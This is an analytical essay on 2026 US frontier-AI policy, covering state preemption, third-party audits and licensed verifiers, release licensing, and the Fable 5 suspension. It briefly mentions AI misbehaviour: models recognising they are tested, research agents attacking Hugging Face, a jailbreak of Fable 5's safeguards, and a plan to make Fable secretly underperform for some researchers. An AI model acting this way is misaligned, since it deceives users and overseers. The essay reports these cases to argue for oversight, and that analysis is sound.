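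The June draft went further and would have displaced state laws on AI development in general for three years. Roll Call reported that these included a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, generally supported the effort but worried about the draft's audits and about trade secrets.

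There are good reasons for a single national rule. A stolen model is as dangerous in Ohio as in California, and federal agencies know things about weapons that states don't. One office with good technical staff might also do better than three offices without them. The July text would improve incident reporting for Californians right away, since it covers theft and loss of control even if no one has been injured and allows fines of up to $1 million a day.

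The common complaint that state laws conflict is weaker for frontier AI than for other areas of AI policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 state AI bills and 150 enacted laws, but the three frontier laws look coordinated. KPMG (2026) suggests that converging state laws could become a national standard in practice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the federal draft was modelled closely on the three laws. The state laws may still diverge, because California's plans for 2027 go well beyond what New York and Illinois have passed.

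Preemption would have its largest cost when a law turned out to be wrong. California needed less than a year to discover that its definition of an incident was too narrow, and a member of the Assembly had a bill ready in December. If the July text had already been federal law, the state would have had to wait for Congress to correct a similar mistake. (California has made the same choice about its own cities and counties, which SB 53 forbids from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.)

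The July clause might also have displaced the wrong laws. Under the summary's wording, a state could no longer require a safety framework from developers, but nothing on the list clearly stops it from setting safety standards or ordering a model shut down, which would burden developers far more. Courts might still block such laws if they interfered with the federal scheme, but Congress would have left that decision to them.

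Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the states' own compromise. All three let a developer meet some state duties by complying with a federal rule that is about as strict or stricter, and a state agency decides which federal rules qualify. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits. The law firm thinks these clauses make a court less likely to find that federal law implicitly displaces the state laws. They wouldn't help against a clause that expressly displaces state law, like the one in the July bill.

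By early December the federal position had moved towards the states, since none of the three bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted as serious would override stronger state laws. If one of them passes in that form, a developer that wants one set of procedures nationwide will probably follow the rules of the strictest large state. OpenAI calls this way of setting a national standard through state laws "reverse federalism", and endorsed it when the three state laws were nearly the same.

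## Who should check what developers say?

A disclosure law works only if the disclosures are true, and neither California nor New York sends anyone to check them. Developers also decide how much to tell. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An outside auditor could look at what the company left out. How much an audit helps depends on what the auditor may see, what standard applies, and who pays for it.

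### Following a plan and having a good one

A compliance audit establishes whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and an adequacy review whether the framework is good enough.

Suppose a developer's framework promises one test of whether each model helps novices grow a pathogen. The developer will release the model unless at least half of the novices succeed. In the test, 45% succeed, so the developer releases the model. A compliance audit would find nothing wrong because the developer followed its framework, but any competent adequacy review would find that the threshold was far too high.

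Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares a compliance audit to a professor glancing at an essay to see that the student stuck to the topic, which takes much less time than judging whether the argument is sound. The comparison is useful, but it understates how hard compliance audits are. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about what the same framework promised, so an auditor would have had to decide whose reading was right before checking anything.

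Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These will probably be compliance audits, because developers in Illinois write their own frameworks, as they do in California, and auditors have little else to measure them against.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of check. Every year, a "large" developer would have to hire a third party to report whether it had substantially complied with its framework, explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls. A "very large" developer would need this audit and would also have to hire a licensed independent verifier to judge whether its framework and practices were good enough. The compliance auditor would need relevant expertise but no licence. Since the July text would also override state rules on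 auditing, the federal audit might have replaced the Illinois one before any Illinois audit had taken place.

### How a licensed verifier would work

Under the July text, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant would then submit a plan describing its tests and metrics, how it would tell a developer to fix a problem, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The plan would also name any subcontractors and give the staff's qualifications. The applicant would have to disclose where its money came from and check its leaders and employees for ties to the AI industry.

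Before granting a licence, a new Under Secretary for AI Security would have to find that the applicant was independent of the industry and that "every element" of the plan was adequate to ensure that the models it covered met the bill's safety standard. An honest official might struggle to say this of any plan, because nobody has a set of tests that ensures a model meets the standard. A very large developer would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first licence went to an organisation with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified.

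Once hired, the verifier could demand unredacted documents, access to computer systems, and interviews with staff. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the verifier would have to report any material limit on its access.

The verifier would report at least every six months. Commerce and the developer would receive each report at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to negotiate a softer version before officials see it. If a report arrived on 1 March, these would be the latest dates for what follows:

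- 15 March: The developer tells the verifier what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations.
- 22 March: The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
- 31 March: The developer sends Commerce its response, including the verifier's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If the verifier later learned something that made its conclusion wrong, it would have seven days to file a new report. If it decided that a model's shortcomings posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order.

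The bill is weakest on problems that are serious but not imminent. Suppose that on 22 March the verifier calls the developer's plans inadequate. The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting its response, but the July text does not expressly require it to carry out the verifier's recommendations. Commerce might be able to add that requirement by regulation, and publication would embarrass the company. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted officials to have ways of making companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. This would improve the bill considerably, because a report every six months is best suited to finding problems that develop slowly.

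A verifier would lose its licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it strayed too far from the plan, if it lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception rewards vigilance but also gives verifiers a reason to recommend every precaution they can think of, since a long list takes little effort and helps protect their licence.

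People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some such protection, few organisations would take the job, and none could pay for a $500 billion disaster anyway. But the protection also means a verifier has little to lose except its licence and reputation.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

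The standard a verifier would apply is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The July text defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. In its simplest form, a model passes if

B > p × h

where B is the expected benefit per year, p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe and h is the harm it would do.

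Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year to its users and could cause a catastrophe costing $500 billion. The model passes if p, the yearly chance of catastrophe, is below 20/500, or 4%. A model with a 3% yearly chance would therefore pass, even though its chance of causing the catastrophe within ten years would be about 26%.

The standard can also let a developer skip precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent. The developer in the earlier liability example refused to spend $100 million on security that would have halved its expected harm of $500 million a year. The model would pass without the better security, because even $500 million in harm is far less than a benefit of $20 billion. A rule that compared the cost of each precaution with the harm it prevents, as courts often do in negligence cases, would require the developer to pay for the better security.

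For very large harms, the formula is strict enough, but nobody can apply it. If a catastrophe could kill 10 million people and the verifier values each life at $10 million, the harm is $100 trillion, and the model passes only if p is below 1 in 5,000. One honest verifier might put p at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000. They would reach opposite verdicts, and no available test could show which was right.

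In practice, verifiers would rely on the tests and metrics in their plans, so "acceptable" would mean whatever Commerce had approved. That may work, but it leaves private organisations to decide what counts as a benefit and how much a life is worth. Drawing on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Dean Ball argues in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that democratic politics should decide how much catastrophic risk to tolerate, while private bodies can work out how to meet the public's goal. By that division, the bill gives verifiers some decisions that belong to the public. Commerce could make some of those decisions itself when it sets minimum requirements for assessments, for example by fixing values for everyone to use or by requiring any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

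### What an auditor has to see

Testing the finished model is not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo is preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the OpenAI timeline supports its case. An evaluator working inside the company in May might have heard about the agents' messages on the server.

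Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to the inside of models, to information about how the company trains them and where it uses its computing power, and to records of how managers made safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and the conclusions mostly cover one system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole company. They recommend level 1, the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

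Suppose a developer claims that none of its test agents reached the internet last quarter. The table outlines what an audit at each level might establish about that claim.

| Level | What the auditor could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test environment that the company demonstrated blocks internet access | Whether the company's other environments do too |
| 2 | Staff and internal records across the company support the claim, and somebody follows up alerts | Whether anyone withheld or altered records |
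| 3 | Logs that the auditor collected and checked independently support the claim | Whether a determined company could still have hidden something |
| 4 | The company did not deceive the auditor about anything that matters | Whether agents will find a new way out next month |

Current reviews are far from the top of this scale. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, Anthropic supplied all of the non-public evidence, which consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. A reviewer can still learn a lot from such evidence.

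Even an accurate audit can go out of date quickly. An auditor who approved OpenAI's controls on 8 July, the day after its hacking tests resumed, would have been wrong within the week. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as safety culture, with automatic monitoring of things that change daily.

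Deep access also makes auditors a target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an auditor holding several developers' secrets would be a much more attractive target. One precaution is to let only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, and only on the developer's premises.

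Anthropic has gone further than the law requires by committing to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company, as Nolan (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. By November, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, evaluators had started work and a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. Amodei now wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators as well as audits; without it, Anthropic could end the access whenever it chose.

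### When the company pays the auditor

The July text would let each developer choose its own verifier. Suppose a strict verifier has a 20% chance of delaying a major release, a lenient one has a 2% chance, and a delay costs the developer $500 million. Choosing the lenient verifier saves the developer $90 million on average, probably far more than any difference in fees.

The verifier's own incentives are not much better. Suppose the contract earns it $5 million a year in profit and its whole business is worth $100 million. If it would lose its licence only after a catastrophe, and the yearly chance of one is 0.1%, going easy on the client costs it an expected $100,000. If Commerce instead had another verifier repeat one assessment in ten, and the repeat always exposed leniency, the expected cost would be $10 million and going easy would no longer pay. The July text would allow repeat assessments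 but wouldn't require any.

Economists have tested similar reforms on pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and three colleagues describe an experiment they ran with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

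The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which reform mattered most. It's also much easier to measure smoke again than to repeat a judgement about a safety framework, so the lesson probably applies best to compliance audits, where a second auditor can check the same logs for anything the first missed.

King expects competition to help, reasoning that no developer wants a verifier that is known to be slow or incompetent, or one that charges more, and that a verifier that does shoddy work risks its licence. But developers, as the customers, want speed and low prices, while strictness protects everyone else. Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that the two largest agencies' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting default as a smaller rival, Fitch,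 took business from them. Verifiers of frontier AI would be under even more pressure to please their clients, because they would have so few possible clients that losing one could ruin them.

Rules on conflicts of interest can reduce the pressure, though none of the rules described here changes who chooses the auditor. For the compliance audit, the July text forbids either side to have a financial stake in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result. For licensed verifiers, it leaves such details to Commerce. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee accountants after the Enron scandal.

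### Evaluators who certify themselves

In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, evaluators would have registered with Commerce and could have taken payment from the developer if the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have had 72 hours to report an imminent risk. These terms resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act, but Anthropic had left out the licence.

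Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's own *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which had said in June that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators.

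Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as replying that the company planned to change the bill's wording to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. This would answer part of the criticism, but a developer might still find a lenient evaluator wherever a state had set no standards. Mowshowitz adds that the evaluator a developer picks may be the government's only way to see inside the company. If so, self-certification would leave officials relying on an evaluator whose competence nobody had checked.

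### Public evaluators and private regulators

The government could do the checking itself. In a June blueprint, OpenAI proposed making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, the government's leading evaluator of frontier models (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Public evaluators don't need a developer's repeat business, and some can see classified information about weapons. But they might struggle to hire enough experts, since developers can pay much more.

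Political pressure is the other worry. Dean Ball's example is the dispute in June over Fable, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Somebody had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and officials had to judge how serious it was. In Ball's account, they had little time or technical background and were already hostile to the company. A specialised private body could have made that technical judgement more calmly. But Ball thinks politics works reasonably well for questions of fairness. For example, Anthropic had at first planned to make Fable secretly give worse answers to people doing certain AI research, and people could understand why users objected without an audit.

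Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such bodies in 2023 under the name "regulatory markets". The government would set the goals and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way of meeting them. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers closely resemble these regulators. Competition can reward better methods if the government can measure results. But the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show whether a regulator has been careful, so the government would have to judge the quality of the work directly.

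CAISI could help with this without becoming a regulator. King wants it to supply shared test methods while other officials handle licences and enforcement. He notes that the June draft of the bill would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Common tests would make a lenient verifier easier to detect, and CAISI's staff could repeat some of the assessments.

Commerce could also assign verifiers to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. The July text already charges large developers a fee to fund their registry. With five very large developers and reviews costing $20 million each, the levy would total $100 million a year, a small sum for companies that spend billions. Developers could no longer choose their verifier, so they might reasonably ask for a way to reject one that had leaked secrets or worked for a rival.

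## Should developers need permission to release a model?

An auditor can warn officials that a developer's safeguards are poor, but the developer can still release the model unless somebody has the power to stop it. Licensing gives an authority that power by making it unlawful to release a model without the authority's approval. To get approval, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough.

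### When nobody replies

Licensing differs most from lighter rules when officials do nothing. Suppose a developer sends them its test results on 1 March and hears nothing back. If the law required only notice, the developer could release the model the same day. If the law set a 30-day waiting period, the developer could release it on 31 March. If the law required a licence, the developer could not release the model until officials granted one.

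An understaffed office therefore lets dangerous models through under a waiting period and holds back harmless ones under a licensing rule. Licensing also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Officials need some evidence that a model is dangerous to stop its release during a waiting period, but they can refuse a licence because the developer's evidence of safety is weak.

American drug law has tried both requiring permission and letting companies proceed unless the regulator objects. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market in the early 1960s by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. After thalidomide had harmed thousands of babies abroad, Congress changed the law in 1962 so that a company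 can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. But a company can still start testing a drug on people 30 days after filing its plan if the FDA doesn't object.

### The company, the training run or the release

Governments could instead license the company, as they do banks. Officials would assess the company's security, managers and staff, and could revoke the licence later. This would cover models used only inside the company, which a release licence misses, but a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model.

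A licence for each training run would apply earliest, before there was a model to steal or misuse. Officials would also have the least evidence, because they could read the developer's plans and count its chips but not test the model.

Most people who talk about licensing AI mean a licence for release, when officials can test a nearly finished model. Such a licence would not have applied to the research model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The law would also have to define release. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations and later to about 150, and it isn't obvious when it should have needed permission. Developers also change their models all the time, so someone would have to decide which changes need a new licence.

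### The case for asking first

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the best-known early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They described three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use, and models can spread quickly through theft, copying or open release. They proposed safety standards, as well as registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were doing. Licensing was one way to enforce the standards. They thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023 but could become justified if later models posed a serious enough risk to public safety.

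The argument for requiring permission is most persuasive where nobody can undo a release, because fines and lawsuits come after the harm. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but one that has published the weights can't get them back.

Licensing also benefits developers, because a company with a licence knows that officials have looked at its model and accepted it. Without a licence, a company can cooperate with officials and still not know whether they accept its model, as Anthropic found out in June.

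Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The government could have this power without requiring licences, if developers may release a model unless officials act to block it. Anthropic's June proposals would also apply only to developers above certain compute and financial thresholds.

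### Why people object

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023) that training costs were falling too fast for a licence to keep powerful models away from people who ignore the law. They preferred to strengthen defences on the assumption that attackers would get such models. They also worried that licensing would concentrate control of AI in a few companies. If most products depended on two or three models, a single flaw could affect many products at once. Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), develops this into a general case for building resilience rather than trying to stop capabilities from spreading.

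Delaying a model's release can be valuable if people use the time well, even though falling costs mean that a licence can't contain a capability permanently. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public while organisations repaired their software, and a licensing office could have required the same of a less careful developer. Delay helps more with software flaws, which people can fix in weeks or months, than with pathogens.

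Regulatory capture is a bigger danger with licences than with reporting duties, because a rival that can't get a licence can't release its model, while one that can't afford to meet a reporting duty pays a fine. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful AI, critics noted that OpenAI would probably be among the first to qualify.

Then there is the cost of delay. Suppose a new model would be worth $20 billion a year to its users and could cause a disaster costing $500 billion. Holding it back for 30 days costs about $1.6 billion. If the review catches half of the models that would otherwise cause the disaster, it is worthwhile when

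p × 0.5 × $500 billion > $1.6 billion

where *p* is the chance that releasing the model without a review leads to the disaster. So *p* has to be above about 0.7%, or 1 in 150. If the review catches only a tenth of such models, *p* has to be above about 3%. For a disaster costing $100 trillion, and a review that catches half, 1 in 30,000 is enough.

The example probably overstates how much people lose during the review, because they can keep using the previous model. If the new model is only a tenth more useful, each of these probabilities falls by a factor of ten. The example also leaves out harmless models that officials refuse by mistake. There may be quite a few of these, because approving a model that causes a disaster would draw wide press coverage, while few people would notice if a useful model came out six months late.

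Delaying a model's release can make people less safe as well as poorer. According to InfoQ (2026), Mythos had surfaced 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. Until defenders have such a model, they have to find those flaws some other way.

Licences for open models also raise a free-speech problem in America. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that film censors had to decide quickly and go to court to justify a refusal. A federal appeals panel used similar reasoning in 1999 against licences for exporting encryption code, although the court later withdrew that decision. If judges treated publishing model weights as speech, officials could not leave a developer waiting indefinitely for a licence. But the comparison with encryption code may fail, because programmers read and discuss code, while nobody reads the billions of numbers that make up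 a model's weights.

### Are models like drugs or aircraft?

Supporters of licensing often point to medicines and aeroplanes. Officials approve both before the public gets them, and most people are glad that they do.

A drug trial answers a fairly clear question, whether patients who take the drug do better than similar patients who don't. It also gives some idea of the side effects. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a particular reaction, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (three divided by the number of people). Rarer reactions often show up only after approval, when many more people take the drug.

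The same rule applies to a model's safeguards. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around them very broadly. If the total was 5,000 hours, the chance of finding one in an hour is probably below 3 in 5,000. But if the model has 200 million users and one in 10,000 of them spends an hour trying, they will spend 20,000 hours in total and could find as many as 12 universal jailbreaks without contradicting the test result.

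The calculation assumes that users are as skilled as the testers, which most aren't, and that they work separately. In practice they share tricks, so one success can quickly become thousands. Drug trials don't need to allow for this, because patients don't look for ways to make a drug harm others. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. A licensing office that demanded perfect resistance would have to refuse every model.

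Aircraft regulators can demand much more than drug regulators. They want a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers calculate this rate from records of how often each part fails, rather than by flying a prototype for a billion hours. Frontier AI lacks such records.

Aviation also shows how a licensing office can come to depend on the companies it licenses. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and American regulators then grounded the plane for 20 months. An office licensing AI models would probably depend even more on the applicant, because it would have less outside knowledge to draw on.

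These comparisons don't rule out a licence with a narrower test. If a model breaks into a hardened practice network, officials could refuse to license it unless the developer passes a check on the model's safeguards and the security of its weights. The check would stop the most careless releases, though passing it wouldn't prove that the model was safe.

### The order that disclaimed licensing

In 2026 the American government tried a lighter approach than requiring permission. It already had testing agreements with several developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agreements dated from 2024.

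Trump then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, according to the text in the Federal Register, which published it on 5 June. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that he had backed away from an expected order in May, which may partly explain why accounts of the timing differ.

The order lets developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they give it to "other trusted partners", who may get it well before the public does. Many accounts instead say that the 30 days come before public release. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow releases.

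The order requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to set the threshold for a covered frontier model, using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, but outsiders can't check the answer. A model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent help with a pathogen would not qualify.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The order relies on money that agencies already have. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about the best models also give attackers a new target.

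Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves all the powers agencies already had and says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer facing a licensing demand under another law therefore could not use section 3(c) to stop it.

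### Fable 5 in June 2026

One developer faced such a demand ten days after Trump signed the order.

- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model of the Mythos class for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards meant to prevent everyday coders from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology. Anthropic said it had tested the safeguards beforehand with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private groups.
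- **By 12 June:** Officials had learned of a jailbreak. InfoQ cites reports that Amazon's security team had flagged it to the White House.
- **12 June, 5:21 p.m. in Washington:** Anthropic received a directive from the government. It had to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls.
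- **That evening:** Anthropic cut off all users of both models, Americans included. It explained later, in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.
- **26 June:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a small group of approved organisations use Mythos 5, as Cyber Security News (2026) recounts.
- **30 June:** Commerce lifted the controls on both models.
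- **1 July:** Anthropic restored access, 19 days after the directive.

American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This rule works for a laboratory that can check its visitors' passports, but an online service with a very large number of users can obey it only by shutting down. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access.

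The controls were a form of licensing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* says Commerce finally dropped a licence requirement in return for security commitments. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. DW gives a similar account, based on a letter from Lutnick seen by Reuters. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

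Several points are still in dispute, including how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If Anthropic's account is right, the order removed very little danger. But Anthropic was defending its own product and could only say that it believed it had seen the report behind the directive, so officials may have known more.

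It is also unclear what changed by 30 June. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said at the outset that officials hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue and put Fable 5 back on sale. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, writes that the government and the company worked together to strengthen the models' security. But the reported terms are mostly promises about future conduct, so the government may have wanted a lasting arrangement with Anthropic as much as a fix.

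The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, so outside lawyers had to work from Anthropic's description.

### A framework that nobody outside could read

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. On 4 August they discussed their design at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The companies agreed to the arrangement, but the administration decided not to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling." CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the arrangement was still unpublished in September.

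Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Officials wanted models in nearly final form, which makes the test results more relevant but leaves little time to fix serious problems. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its employees' access. If officials enforce that, the review restricts internal use as well as release, at least for a month.

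The framework apparently leaves out models with published weights. This is backwards from a safety point of view, because Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours from servers it controlled, whereas nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded. There may be practical reasons for the gap. Washington worries most about open models from China, whose developers are unlikely to volunteer them for an NSA test. The gap also worried some American companies that publish weights, which feared that customers would prefer models the government had reviewed.

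Developers were already cooperating with the government before the August meeting. Forlini says the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cybersecurity model. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell which later models went through a review or whether officials ever asked for a delay.

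In September the government turned to how developers run themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Duball describes as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Within days Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and told it to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

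The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the first dates with them, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the controls should keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways, plainly a response to the summer's break-ins. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments requires a company to ask permission before releasing a model.

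### Had voluntary review become licensing?

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the June order voluntary in form but noted how much official machinery it created. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), asked whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates." By August, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, was complaining of a "de facto licensing regime."

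A voluntary review can become compulsory in practice if refusing is risky enough. Suppose that a 30-day review costs a developer $100 million in delayed sales, and that an order like the one in June would cost it $1 billion. A developer that thinks only about money will submit its model if it believes the review lowers the chance of an order by more than ten percentage points. After June, a developer could reasonably have believed this. It may have been wrong, since Anthropic had worked with the government before launching Fable 5 and received an order anyway.

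Thierer's phrase fits Anthropic fairly well but doesn't yet fit the industry. Anthropic's arrangement after 30 June looks a lot like a licence, because the company had to cooperate on future releases to keep its current models free of a licence requirement, and Commerce could decide that it hadn't done enough. OpenAI and Google gave officials early access, but they had commercial reasons to do so, and no public evidence shows that either asked for permission or feared a refusal. A developer of open models seems to face no review at all.

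Anthropic's arrangement is a poor form of licensing, if it is licensing at all. Under a proper licence, a developer knows what it must prove and can proceed once it has proved it. This arrangement lets officials stop a release without giving the company either of those protections.

### Would a statute have restrained the government?

Anthropic's complaint in June was mostly about procedure. The directive took effect immediately, gave no specific reasons and applied no published standard. A decent licensing statute would fix these problems by requiring officials to state the danger in writing, show the developer as much of the evidence as they can safely share, decide by a deadline and defend the decision before a judge.

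If Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as seems likely, Anthropic had little chance of getting that from a court, because the Act exempts export decisions from the general law that lets companies challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. Congress had reason to exempt them, since judges are badly placed to assess which foreign army might want a particular machine tool. That reason is weaker when an export decision in practice takes a product away from millions of Americans.

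The standard matters as much as the procedure. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk. If Anthropic's description of the jailbreak is accurate, a few minor, known flaws probably would not have met that test.

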